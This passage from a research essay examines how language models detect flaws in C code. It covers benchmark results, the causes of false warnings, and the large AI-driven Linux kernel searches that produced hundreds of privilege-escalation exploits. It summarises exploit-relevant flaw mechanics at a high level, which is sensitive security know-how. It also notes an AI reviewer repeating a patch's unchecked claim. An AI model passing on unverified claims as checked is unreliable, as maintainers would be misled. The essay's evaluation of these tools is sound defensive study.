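Four days after Torvalds replied, an automated reviewer based on Claude also read the proposed revert. It correctly found that the lines to be removed had no effect, because the lookup returns NULL when it finds nothing. But it also rated the patch's explanation as good and repeated the claim about 2021, which it took from the patch's description without checking it.

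### A real race in a report that looked like AI

A report from May 2026 had many of the same warning signs and turned out to be right. It concerned ZCRX, a feature that lets a network card write incoming data straight into a program's memory. When the kernel shuts down one arrangement of this feature, it has to do two things, and it did them in this order:

```c
uninstall_provider(...);  /* revokes the card's access to the memory */
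close_queue(...);         /* stops the card's queue */
```

The queue is still running between the two calls. A thread on another processor can take an entry whose memory address the first call has already cleared, and the card may then write to the wrong place.

Jacob Bachmeyer, a reader of the security mailing list oss-security, wrote that the report read like AI output and asked which system had helped, but he raised no technical objection. Two things about the report were odd: its proposed fix came as a picture, and its author admitted to having no crash and no test on a running system. The author later said that tracing the code as it ran had shown the gap opening, but that no bad write had happened.

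Daniel Borkmann, who works on the kernel's networking code, thanked the reporter the next day and posted a fix that swapped the two calls. He then agreed to credit the reporter in the final version. It isn't clear from the exchange whether a language model found the bug or only helped write it up.

Like the i915 report, this one included no crash. But it identified two calls in one function that the kernel's other shutdown paths make in the opposite order, and Borkmann could confirm that by reading a few lines. The i915 contributor relied on a crash that never appeared, and to refute the claim the maintainers had to trace a reference through another function and a design change from five years earlier.

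The substantive doubts about ZCRX concerned how much the race mattered. Solar Designer, who moderates oss-security, noted that the kernel appeared to allow this feature only to programs with network administration rights on the host machine. If so, almost anyone who could trigger the race would already control the system, and he asked whether it was a security issue at all. The published entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-74285* (2026), lists kernel 7.1.0 as affected and 7.1.5 as fixed. It rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10, assuming that an attacker needs only low privileges.

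## How much of the trouble comes from code the model has not seen?

The i915 report described a race that could not happen, because an earlier function had already taken the reference that seemed to be missing. A language model may make this mistake because the earlier function was not in its input, because it overlooked the line that takes the reference, or because it failed to recognize that the line raises a count. Supplying more code solves only the first problem, and it makes any single line easier to overlook.

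### Verdicts that depend on the caller

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, argue that most tests of vulnerability detection don't include enough code for anyone to answer them correctly. They surveyed 81 papers from leading journals and conferences, and 88% of the papers defined the task as deciding from a single function whether it contained a security flaw. Even the unchecked version of `read_slot` is safe if every caller checks the index first. Someone who sees only the function can tell which calls would be unsafe, but not whether the program ever makes them.

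To find out how common this is, two researchers spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions, mostly in C, that three popular collections label as vulnerable. Only 151 contained the flaw, and in every case the researchers needed information from outside the function to confirm it. About half of the flaws depended on another function that the code calls, and most of the rest depended on the arguments that callers pass in. A few depended on a type, a global setting or the user's system. In the image library JasPer, for example, the size of one buffer depends on a compile-time option.

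The team then took 90 functions labeled as secure and tried to invent a caller that would make each one unsafe. They succeeded for 82.

This standard is strict, because almost no C function can be judged on its own if a reviewer must prove that a bad value can actually reach it. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) reports a lower figure. Claude Opus 4.8, given each function and a summary of its flaw, judged that 99 of 138 vulnerable functions (72%) needed evidence from outside the function. One of them, in the communications library PJSIP, reads the next character of a text without checking that any text remains. Whether it reads past the end depends on a type definition and a caller.

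The same thing happens with locks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, describe a flaw in a Linux driver for sharing USB devices over a network. The function looked roughly like this:

```c
void put_busid_priv(struct bus_id_priv *p)
{
    spin_unlock(&p->lock);
}
```

The repair adds a NULL check because the callers passed NULL on some error paths, and the function then tried to release a lock that did not exist. Nothing in the original function shows that this could happen.

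### What this does to test scores

Low scores on function-level tests are harder to interpret when the model can't see the surrounding code. A model that flags a repaired function may be basing its answer on a caller that the project doesn't have, and the test will count that answer as a false positive. Requiring a yes or no answer also encourages the unsupported claims about unseen functions found in models' explanations.

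High scores are doubtful too. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appears in a function. On BigVul, one of the most popular collections, it reached an F1 score of 86, against 96 for the best published method. It scored 62 against 68 on a second collection, but only 11 against 48 on a third. A program that ignores word order cannot detect whether a check comes before the access it protects, so a high score on BigVul is weak evidence of understanding. Paired tests are less vulnerable to this problem because the flawed and repaired versions share nearly all their words.

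Some tests did not give the model the whole function. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined 15 papers on vulnerability detection and found that eight used at least one model with an input limit of 512 tokens or less. Many vulnerable functions are longer than that, so the model may never have received the flawed line.

Missing context does not excuse a model for misdescribing code it can see. StarChat warned about a NULL pointer three lines below the check for it, and no caller could have made that warning correct. Missing context is therefore a reason to doubt verdict scores, but much less a reason to doubt the counts of false statements about visible checks.

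Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, go further and argue that models only seem bad at this task because tests withhold context. They built 2,000 pairs of flawed and repaired programs with the surrounding information included, and report 67% accuracy for the leading models of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But the models were still wrong about a third of the time even with that context, so missing code cannot be the whole explanation.

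*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) has the model report the conditions under which a function would be unsafe, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. For the unchecked `read_slot`, a good answer would be "unsafe if a caller can pass an index outside the table". The study scores this approach by how many findings a person has to examine, on average, before confirming one known flaw.

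### Whole projects instead of functions

If missing code were the main problem, tools that can read an entire project should make few mistakes. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven such tools in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*. Two were general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6). Five were specialized tools that call a language model at fixed steps of an analysis, and four were traditional static analyzers.

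The first test used 265 known flaws, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java. The C flaws were memory leaks, use-after-frees and uses of NULL pointers. The test included no races or out-of-bounds accesses, so the results do not show how well these tools judge locks or bounds checks. The table lists every tool that found any of the C and C++ flaws.

| Tool | Memory leaks (of 50) | Use-after-frees (of 25) | NULL pointers (of 35) |
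|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 40 | 9 | 16 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 34 | 10 | 22 |
| CodeQL (traditional) | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Using the same model, RepoAudit found 2 flaws and Codex found 66. RepoAudit starts from a preset list of operations, has the model describe the paths that lead from them, and applies fixed rules to the descriptions. Codex can search anywhere in the code. Replacing the older models inside the specialized tools with GPT-5.4 barely raised their recall, so recall seems to depend heavily on what code a tool lets its model examine.

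### Why the warnings were false

In the second test, Li, Jiang and colleagues ran the tools on 24 live projects and modules, including parts of the Linux kernel. They sampled 6,442 warnings and had Codex judge each one, then checked 621 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 94%. Of the sampled warnings, 5,896 (92%) were false. Codex also judged its own reports, which could have favored it. But the hand checks covered up to five true and five false reports per tool and project, so they probably included most of Codex's 44 reports.

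The team then sorted the false warnings by cause, using categories they had developed by reading 355 reports themselves. Codex again did most of the sorting, and people agreed with 88% of the labels they checked. Three categories account for most of the false warnings.

Truncated context, with 861 cases, means that the tool did not follow the code across functions or files. Claude Code made this mistake in the kernel's memory management. It reported a leak in a function that allocates a cache and may then return early without freeing it. In simplified form, the function and its caller look like this:

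```c
int create_cache(struct pool *pool)
{
    pool->handles = new_cache();
    ...
    if (failed)
        return -1;       /* handles is still allocated */
    ...
}

/* in the caller */
if (create_cache(pool) < 0)
    goto err;
...
err:
    destroy_pool(pool);  /* frees handles */
```

The function stores the cache in the caller's `pool`, and the caller frees it when anything fails. Claude Code could have opened the caller's code, but it reported a leak without following the cleanup all the way through.

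In 543 cases, the tool had reached the right part of the code but overlooked something that makes it safe, such as a check, an initial value or a call that frees memory. StarChat's false warning about a NULL pointer would belong in this group.

Misclassified program points are by far the largest category, with 3,734 cases. In these cases, the tool treated a harmless operation as dangerous or misjudged what a function does. In C++, `new` is a keyword that allocates memory, but in C it can be a variable name. One model treated a variable called `new` as a pointer to newly allocated memory and warned that it might be NULL. The tool IRIS made a similar mistake in Java projects, where it treated `Map.put()`, which stores a value in a table, as an operation that an attacker could abuse.

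The causes differ between kinds of tool. The percentages below come from adding up the counts for the individual tools.

| Cause of the false warning | Coding agents (112) | Specialized model-based tools (3,896) | Traditional analyzers (1,888) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated context | 20 (18%) | 310 (8%) | 531 (28%) |
| Overlooked point | 22 (20%) | 340 (9%) | 181 (10%) |
| Misclassified point | 46 (41%) | 2,962 (76%) | 726 (38%) |
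| Other | 24 (21%) | 284 (7%) | 450 (24%) |

Truncated context was a bigger problem for traditional analyzers than for tools that use a model. Analyzers such as CodeQL follow data between points configured in advance, and they fail to follow it when the code takes a longer route. The model-based tools went wrong far more often by misunderstanding code than by not seeing it. IRIS with the old GPT-4 skews that comparison, because it produced 1,640 of the 2,962 misclassifications, all of them in Java. Without it, misclassified points still make up 65% of the specialized tools' false warnings.

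The counting method also favors misclassification, because each warning gets only one label and the team looked for a misclassified point first. If a tool misjudged a function because it had not seen the function's definition, the warning was probably counted as misclassified. The 861 cases attributed to missing context are therefore better treated as a minimum.

Project conventions make it hard to separate errors caused by unseen code from other errors, because a tool can miss a convention even when it has all of the project's code. CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings on the multimedia software gpac, and 4,827 of them concerned functions that never return NULL as the project uses them, so their callers do not check for it.

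In other cases a tool needs facts about how the project is built. The text editor Vim has two functions with the same name, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system, and no single build contains both. A model found two consecutive calls to the function and assumed that the first ran the Haiku version and the second ran the Windows version. This cannot happen in any run of the program, and the model made the mistake even though all the code was available.

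Only 9 of Codex's 44 reports were false, against 103 of Claude Code's 131. Codex ran about 32 searches and other commands per report, while Claude Code ran about 21. None of Codex's false reports came from truncated context. The extra searching may explain Codex's lower rate of false reports, but the two agents also run different models, and nine false reports are too few to say much about causes.

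### Flaws in code the agents never examined

Missing information explains more of the flaws that agents miss than of the false alarms they raise. In C and C++, Codex missed 44 of the 110 known flaws and Claude Code missed 45. Li, Jiang and colleagues traced 40 of each agent's misses to one of two problems. The agent either did not recognize the project's own functions for jobs such as allocating and freeing memory, or recognized them but did not examine every place that calls them.

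One missed leak was in a file of more than 17,000 lines. The code allocates a message with `nlmsg_new` and returns on one branch without freeing it. Both agents searched the file for allocation functions, but neither identified `nlmsg_new` as one, so they never reasoned about the branch. The flaws the agents missed were generally in larger files than the ones they found.

Claude Code missed a leak in the image software ImageMagick for a different reason. The code was roughly this:

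```c
pixels = allocate(size);
...
if (error)
    return 0;       /* pixels is never freed */
...
release(pixels);
```

Claude Code had found both the allocation and the release. It judged the early return safe because of the later release, but the program never reaches that release if it returns early.

To see how much the unfamiliar functions mattered, the team gave four tools a list of each project's own functions for allocating and freeing memory, then reran the leak test.

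| Tool | Leaks found without the list (of 50) | Leaks found with the list (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 40 | 48 |
| Codex | 34 | 45 |
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |
| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | 0 | 24 |

Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 2. The agents already had access to all the code, so the gain came from telling them what some of that code was for. Kernel developers apply the same idea when they write subsystem guides for AI reviewers.

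This is close to a best case. The lists were complete, which a project's own documentation may not be. Leaks also suit this kind of help, because each allocation needs a matching release and the agent can use a list of names to pair them. Use-after-free bugs depend more on the order of events. Neither agent found more than 40% of them, and Li, Jiang and colleagues did not test whether lists help there. They also report only how many leaks the tools found with the lists, so false alarms may have risen as well.

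### Why C is harder than JavaScript

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) compared languages using 95 published flaws that an AI system had found. The flaws come from eight projects: four in C (OpenSSL, curl, GnuTLS and the Apache web server) and four web applications in PHP and JavaScript. The researchers told each model which files to examine, and those files had a median total of 911 lines. They counted a flaw as found only if the model's report matched its path through the code, cause, condition for an attack and impact. Each model had four attempts.

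All ten models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5.6 luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the results do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 would find.

In one version of the test, a model first wrote a short briefing on what the component does and where outside data enters it. It could also request up to three text searches of the project. The table shows the results with this added context.

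| Language | Flaws | Share found, weakest to strongest model | Missed by every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 71–100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 50–73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 16–62% | 9 |

Nine of the eleven flaws that no model found were in C, including subtle mistakes in how curl tracks certificate checks.

Part of the gap may come from the kinds of flaws involved, since memory errors occur mostly in C, but the gap also appears within a single kind. Among authorization and authentication flaws, an average of 8.1 of the ten models found each flaw in JavaScript, compared with 5.8 in PHP and 3.0 in C. In *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models*, Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and Dahlén (2024) had already found that much smaller models did better on JavaScript than on C and C++, and that their performance was only weakly linked to the complexity of the code.

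Simecek and colleagues speculate that in the web applications, a reader can usually see within the target files where untrusted data comes in, while in the C projects, the danger builds up over many calls and the evidence may be in a file the model never received. Another possible explanation is that experts have studied OpenSSL and curl for years, so the flaws left for an AI system to find were probably hard ones.

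Missing code does not seem to be the main difficulty, because the briefing and searches helped only a little. Across all ten models, they raised the share of flaws found from 51.9% to 54.1%, a difference that could be chance. The number of flaws that every model missed fell from 16 to 11, but the models also produced 25% more findings to check. However, three text searches may be too few to find a flaw that develops over many calls.

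The benchmark also has a built-in slant. Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE, the company whose system first found these flaws. They used a language model to score the results. Every target contained a flaw, so the test does not measure false positives.

### When more code makes a reviewer worse

Longer input can hurt even when part of it is relevant. In Heelan's tests, o3 found the known ksmbd flaw in 8 of 100 runs when given 3,300 lines, but in only 1 of 100 when given 12,000. *Trace Gadgets* (2025) isolated the effect by asking models to predict a function's output with unrelated functions placed around it. Accuracy fell as the number of unrelated functions grew, and it fell most for small models. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025), models found fewer flaws in larger files, and fewer still when the flaw was near the end.

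*Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025) found that models did somewhat better on longer functions, and that a flaw's position within the function made no difference. A long function may contain more of the evidence a reviewer needs, whereas a long file contains mostly other functions.

Even closely related code can hinder a model. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested four inexpensive models on flaws in functions that interact with others, mostly in C. In one example from libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, a function reports success but hands back a NULL pointer, and its caller uses the pointer without checking for NULL. Each function looks reasonable alone. The researchers showed the models each flawed function by itself, then with the functions it calls, then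 with its callers.

GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 74% of the flawed functions when given each one alone, but only 54% when also given the functions it calls. GPT-5 Mini fell from 88% to 77% when given each function along with the functions that call it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed above 90% throughout, with no significant change.

These figures measure only recall, because every function in the test was flawed. The steady results of Haiku and Gemini may therefore partly reflect a tendency to answer "vulnerable". The two GPT models' recall dropped with the extra code, but that code might also have made them less likely to flag sound functions, which the test did not measure.

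Choosing the context carefully helps some models. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that adding unfiltered callers, called functions and global variables lowered the accuracy of two small fine-tuned models by 0.5 to 3.2 points. They then had a language model pick out the relevant pieces and trained a model to reason about them step by step. The trained model's accuracy was 65% to 74%, compared with 57% to 64% for the better of the two small models. The selected context did not help without this training.

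The benefit is less clear for stronger models. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran four models as agents on a large TypeScript project with flaws that were not yet public. One setup used a minimal prompt, another used a detailed prompt with advice on flaw types and common false positives, and a third added a map of which functions call which. The table shows the average number of confirmed security flaws per run.

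| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and call map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasize the difference between the minimal prompt and the full setup, which is large for the weaker models and zero for GPT-5.5. But in the middle column, the detailed prompt alone did better than the full setup for every model except Gemma. GLM's runs with the map cost about a third as much as those without, so the map may have led the model to stop looking sooner. Each figure averages only two runs, and results varied a good deal between runs. On 21 known flaws in C and C++, each model found one or two more with the added context, a gain too small to rule out luck.

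An agent that can open any file has less need for someone to choose its context, but it must know what to look for. In *SecVulEval* (2025), models did poorly when asked which outside code they needed to judge a C or C++ function, and often left out global variables and type definitions. The models of 2026 may choose better, but the `nlmsg_new` example suggests the problem remains. So far, short notes on what a project's own functions do have helped models more than extra source code has, at least for finding leaks. Such notes would not have helped Claude Code with the early return in ImageMagick, because it had already found both relevant lines.

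## If models make these mistakes, how do they find so many real flaws?

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models Hu and colleagues audited. When given one function at a time, it judged both the flawed and the repaired version correctly in fewer than a quarter of pairs, about the rate expected from coin tosses. In July 2026, OpenAI used the same model to search the Linux kernel and found 166 flaws that could each give an ordinary user full control of a machine. In October, a newer model found 948.

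### OpenAI's search of the kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, 2026, describes the October run. The run used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, and cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's own prices. All 948 flaws are local privilege escalations, which let someone with a limited account become an administrator.

*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) outlines a search that ran in stages. Scout agents picked the parts of the kernel most worth auditing, and analyst agents read those parts and flagged suspicious logic. A validation stage then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in isolated virtual machines. Other agents checked whether a reproduced flaw gave administrator rights, and drafted a patch. People reviewed the findings before OpenAI sent them to the kernel's maintainers, according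 to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the numbers at each stage.

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 |
| Working demonstrations of administrator access | 1,169 |
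| Distinct flaws behind those demonstrations | 948 |

Validation rejected 584 of the suspected flaws, or 25%. This is only a rough guide to how often the analysts were wrong. Some of the 584 may be real flaws that the tests failed to trigger, and some of the remaining 1,724 may be duplicates, since the 1,169 demonstrations covered only 948 distinct flaws.

The run also produced 291 demonstrations that leak information. Radar Digital sorts the flaws by what they let an attacker do, so its figures do not show how many came from missing checks and how many from races.

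The July run with GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 flaws and cost $513,690, or about $3,090 per flaw. The October run cost $1,279 per flaw. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that both runs used the same harness (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools). Kernel developers had spent the three months between the runs fixing flaws.

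### Old flaws in well-tested code

Anthropic had reported similar results in April. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model had gained administrator rights on Linux and other systems by exploiting "subtle race conditions" and other flaws. They gave no details of those races because more than 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched.

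They did explain a patched flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw had been there for 27 years and combines a missing bounds check, an integer overflow and a NULL pointer. In TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, the sender numbers its bytes and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but did not check the start. The missing check was usually harmless. A later line could write through a NULL pointer, but only if the start of the range came both before one number and after a larger one, which sounds impossible.

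It is possible because the numbers wrap around to zero after reaching their maximum value. To compare two of them, the code subtracts one from the other and checks the sign of the result. With 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255, a difference above 127 counts as negative. Suppose the two limits are 20 and 30, and the range starts at 150.

| Comparison | Difference | Read as | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
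| 150 with 20 | 130 | −126 | 150 comes before 20 |
| 150 with 30 | 120 | 120 | 150 comes after 30 |

The comparison works only for numbers that are close together, and the missing check let a distant one through. To find this flaw, Mythos Preview had to identify a check that covered only one end of a range and then determine how the unchecked value affected a later comparison, both of which earlier models did badly.

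It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. A table there uses the value 65,535 to mean "no owner", but a counter elsewhere can reach 65,535, and the code then writes out of bounds. Carlini and colleagues did not think the flaw was critical, but fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it for 16 years. Other Anthropic models have also found memory flaws in the Linux kernel. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, Carlini told a conference that Claude Code had found several heap buffer overflows (writes past the end of allocated memory) there, though he had never found one himself.

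GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) is a use-after-free in the Linux kernel's futex code. Futexes (fast userspace mutexes) let the threads of ordinary programs wait for one another with as little help from the kernel as possible. Whittaker (2026) explains in *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* that incorrect handling of the function `remove_waiter()` could leave the kernel with a pointer to freed memory. The security company Nebula Security found the flaw with its AI system, VEGA, and newer kernels contain the fix. Whittaker does not mention how many attempts VEGA needed or how many false reports it produced.

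The best-documented race of the year is CVE-2026-53264, in the Linux kernel code that schedules network packets. One function read entries under RCU, while another could free an entry without waiting for those readers to finish. The fix makes the second function wait. Lee Jia Jie, an intern at the security company STAR Labs with no previous kernel experience, used AI to find the flaw and produce a crash that proved it. *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Lee still saw blind spots and reasoning failures in the AI, and thought detailed knowledge of a subsystem remained important for finding what it misses.

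### Finding one flaw and judging every function

In a test such as the one by Hu and colleagues, a model must judge every function it is shown, and each mistake lowers its score. Mistakes matter less in a search, because the model can choose where to look, give up on code it cannot work out, and try again later. It succeeds as soon as one attempt finds a real flaw.

Finding a flaw also requires a different kind of proof from showing that code is safe. A reviewer can show that `read_slot` is dangerous without its bounds check by finding one caller that asks for entry 8 of an 8-entry table, but has to rule out every such caller to show that it is safe. With threads, one bad interleaving proves that a flaw exists, while showing that the code is safe means ruling out every bad interleaving.

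A single example can also be tested. Going by Hu and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged about 56% of flawed functions and 38% of repaired ones. Suppose a model with those rates reads 1,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, and its reports are then tested. The test confirms 80% of the real flaws and wrongly confirms one false report in a thousand.

| | Real flaws | Sound functions |
|---|---|---|
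| In the code | 10 | 990 |
| Flagged by the model | 5.6 | 376 |
| Confirmed by the test | 4.5 | 0.4 |

Testing the reports reduces the share that are false from more than 98% to about 8%, without improving the model's judgment. This requires 382 tests, which a machine can run, and still leaves more than half of the flaws in the code.

OpenAI's agents did far better than this before any testing, since 75% of the flaws they suspected could later be reproduced. They had an advantage over the audited models because they could read other parts of the kernel and did not have to give a verdict on everything they read.

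A search for flaws looks better when there is a reliable test for that type of flaw. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify. A tool called Address Sanitizer watches a running program and stops it at an invalid memory access, so a false report does not trigger it. The team sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by the older Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

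Races are harder to confirm by testing. At first, Lee's test needed more than 15 minutes to hit the right timing for CVE-2026-53264, so a validation stage with a ten-minute limit would have rejected a real flaw. Searches that depend on such tests will tend to undercount races.

Writing a patch is more like judging code than searching it for flaws. A crash can prove that a flaw exists, but a correct patch has to work for every input and every order of the threads, which no single execution can prove. The 948 patches from OpenAI's run are therefore proposals. By the end of the ten days of the run and its analysis, 61 of the flaws had fixes in the kernel and 43 more had fixes on the way, and some of those fixes were the independent work of kernel developers. Models repaired very few of the hard kernel bugs in Bai and colleagues' test.

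### What repeated runs add

Repetition helps a searcher much more than it helps a judge. Heelan's 100 runs of o3 on a known ksmbd flaw provide realistic rates. If the chance of finding the flaw is p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At his rates of p = 0.08 and 0.28 false reports per run, this gives:

| Runs | Chance of finding the flaw | Correct reports expected | False reports expected |
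|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 57% | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 92% | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 99.98% | 8 | 28 |

A model that misses the flaw 11 times out of 12 will therefore probably find it within ten runs. But 78% of the reports are false in every row, because extra runs add true and false reports in the same proportion. After thirty runs, somebody has to pick out two or three correct reports from about eleven. An automatic test could do most of that work. Without one, a person has to spend time reading the reports from each extra run.

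The 92% figure is imprecise because eight hits in 100 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. At those rates, the chance of finding the flaw at least once in thirty runs would be between 71% and 99%. The rate also depends on how much code the model reads. At the 1% rate Heelan saw with the longer input, thirty runs would have only a 26% chance of finding the flaw, and a 95% chance would take about 300 runs.

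Carlini and colleagues worked on that scale, running Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000. They got several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the total cost is the more useful figure.

### When more runs do not help

The formula is reasonable for one flaw and one prompt, because each run starts afresh. It goes wrong when someone applies an average rate to a whole collection of flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model finds an average of 8 per run. If every flaw has an 8% chance of being found in each run, the model will find about 92 of them in thirty runs. But the model might have an 80% chance of finding each of 10 flaws and no chance of finding the other 90. The average is the same, but after thirty runs the model will have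 found only those 10 flaws.

Real models are somewhere in between, and there is good evidence that some flaws are close to the zero end. Hu and colleagues' main evaluation included flaws that no model found, and Simecek and colleagues reported others that all ten of their models missed in four attempts each. A stronger model might find some of these flaws, but running the same models a few more times probably would not.

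A team can get around this by varying what each run does. Carlini and colleagues had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then started each agent on a different file, highest-rated first. This stops hundreds of agents from reporting the same bug. It does not help with a file the model wrongly rated 1, or with a kind of mistake the model cannot recognize in any file. A different model might do better in these cases, but two models trained on similar text may miss the same mistakes.

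If a second copy of the model reviews the reports, it may accept an error for the same reason the first copy made it. In Hu and colleagues' cache example, a misleading comment fooled both the model and its reviewer. Anthropic's setup also ended with another Mythos Preview agent checking whether each report was real and interesting. But the first agent had usually run the program by then, and the last one mainly removed bugs too minor to matter.

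### Are the limits fading, or does checking hide them?

One explanation for the successes of 2026 is that newer models make the old mistakes less often. The strongest evidence is OpenAI's pair of kernel runs, in which the number of flaws rose from 166 to 948 with the same harness, so the difference must come largely from the model. The October run also cost 2.4 times as much, so flaws per dollar is a fairer comparison, and that also rose by a factor of about 2.4. In June, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) described a kernel search with the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber that flagged hundreds of issues and automatically produced 24 working privilege escalations.

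In 2025, the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman counted about one security report a week that an AI had hallucinated, according to *Quote of the week* (2025). TechSpot (2026) reported that by September 2026 he was showing a graph in which the number of CVEs fixed per kernel release had risen from around 500 to nearly 2,000, largely because of AI. Many more people were searching by then, so the increase doesn't measure how much the models improved. Most of these flaws are lower priority and often in old or obscure drivers, according to the Phoronix report quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). Searching code like this, where flaws are plentiful, can turn up many of them.

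The number of proven flaws can also jump because models get better at proving them. Carlini and colleagues ran their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points to open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, a little over twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The ability to turn a flaw into a working attack had grown much faster than the ability to cause a crash. If the same is true of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed some of the 948 flaws in July without managing to prove they were exploitable.

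The other explanation is that models still misread code about as often, but checks remove their mistakes before anyone counts them. OpenAI's own account, *Patch the Planet*, supports this for mid-2026. It says that frontier models "produce a high volume of false positives", which is why engineers from the security company Trail of Bits reviewed every issue by hand before a maintainer saw it. In one of their automated searches, each finding went through two separate checks for false positives before that review. Opus 4.6 achieved its clean record on Firefox with the help of Address Sanitizer, so the record does not show how many wrong ideas the model had before it ran the program.

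Checking must explain much of GPT-5.6 Sol's success, because the model found 166 flaws despite doing no better than chance on pairs of functions. Access to the rest of the kernel would also have helped. The explanation is less clear for GPT-6 Cyber, whose results are too much better than GPT-5.6 Sol's for checking alone to explain. Some of the gain probably came from reading code more accurately, and a paired test without tools, like the one its predecessor took, would show how much. The OpenBSD flaw is evidence that Mythos Preview can sometimes follow a check, a calculation and a pointer all the way through, but that flaw and the other findings took about a thousand runs.

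One result suggests that judgment has improved in at least one respect. Human experts reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. But those reports had already passed the earlier checks, and rating the severity of a confirmed flaw is a different task from recognizing that code has no flaw.

### How many flaws did the searches miss?

Recall is the share of existing flaws that a search finds. It can't be calculated from the number found alone, and the total in real code is unknown. If the kernel had 1,000 flaws of this type in October, OpenAI's search found nearly all of them, but if it had 10,000, the search found fewer than a tenth.

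A large count can be misleading. In the July run, GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 serious flaws in the kernel, a remarkable result at the time. Three months later, the same harness found 948. Unless most of those were introduced after July, GPT-5.6 Sol had overlooked or failed to prove hundreds of them. A stronger model may likewise find many flaws that the October run missed.

Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second search found 40% of the flaws on the first list. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 80 flaws are 40% of the total, so the total is 200. Together the two searches found 140 different flaws, so about 60 remain.

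Ecologists use this method to count animals. It assumes that the two searches are independent, which AI searches probably are not. An AI system called KyleBot reported CVE-2026-53264 separately from Lee, although the flaw had been in the kernel for two or three years. One coincidence proves little, but if models tend to find the same flaws, the two lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate of remaining flaws will be too low.

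## Which tools can catch a model's mistakes?

OpenAI's agents tried to reproduce every flaw they suspected and failed for a quarter of them. Reproducing a flaw requires a way to detect the error, because many memory errors and races do not crash the machine. For example, a read past the end of a table often just returns a wrong number. The Linux kernel has several tools that detect these errors without relying on a model's explanation.

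| Claim to check | Tool | When the tool checks it |
|---|---|---|
| An access is out of bounds or uses freed memory | KASAN | while the kernel runs |
| Two threads access the same data without ordering | KCSAN | while the kernel runs |
| Threads can end up waiting for each other forever | lockdep, DEPT | while the kernel runs |
| Code runs without the lock it needs | Clang's context analysis | when the compiler builds the kernel |

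### Memory errors

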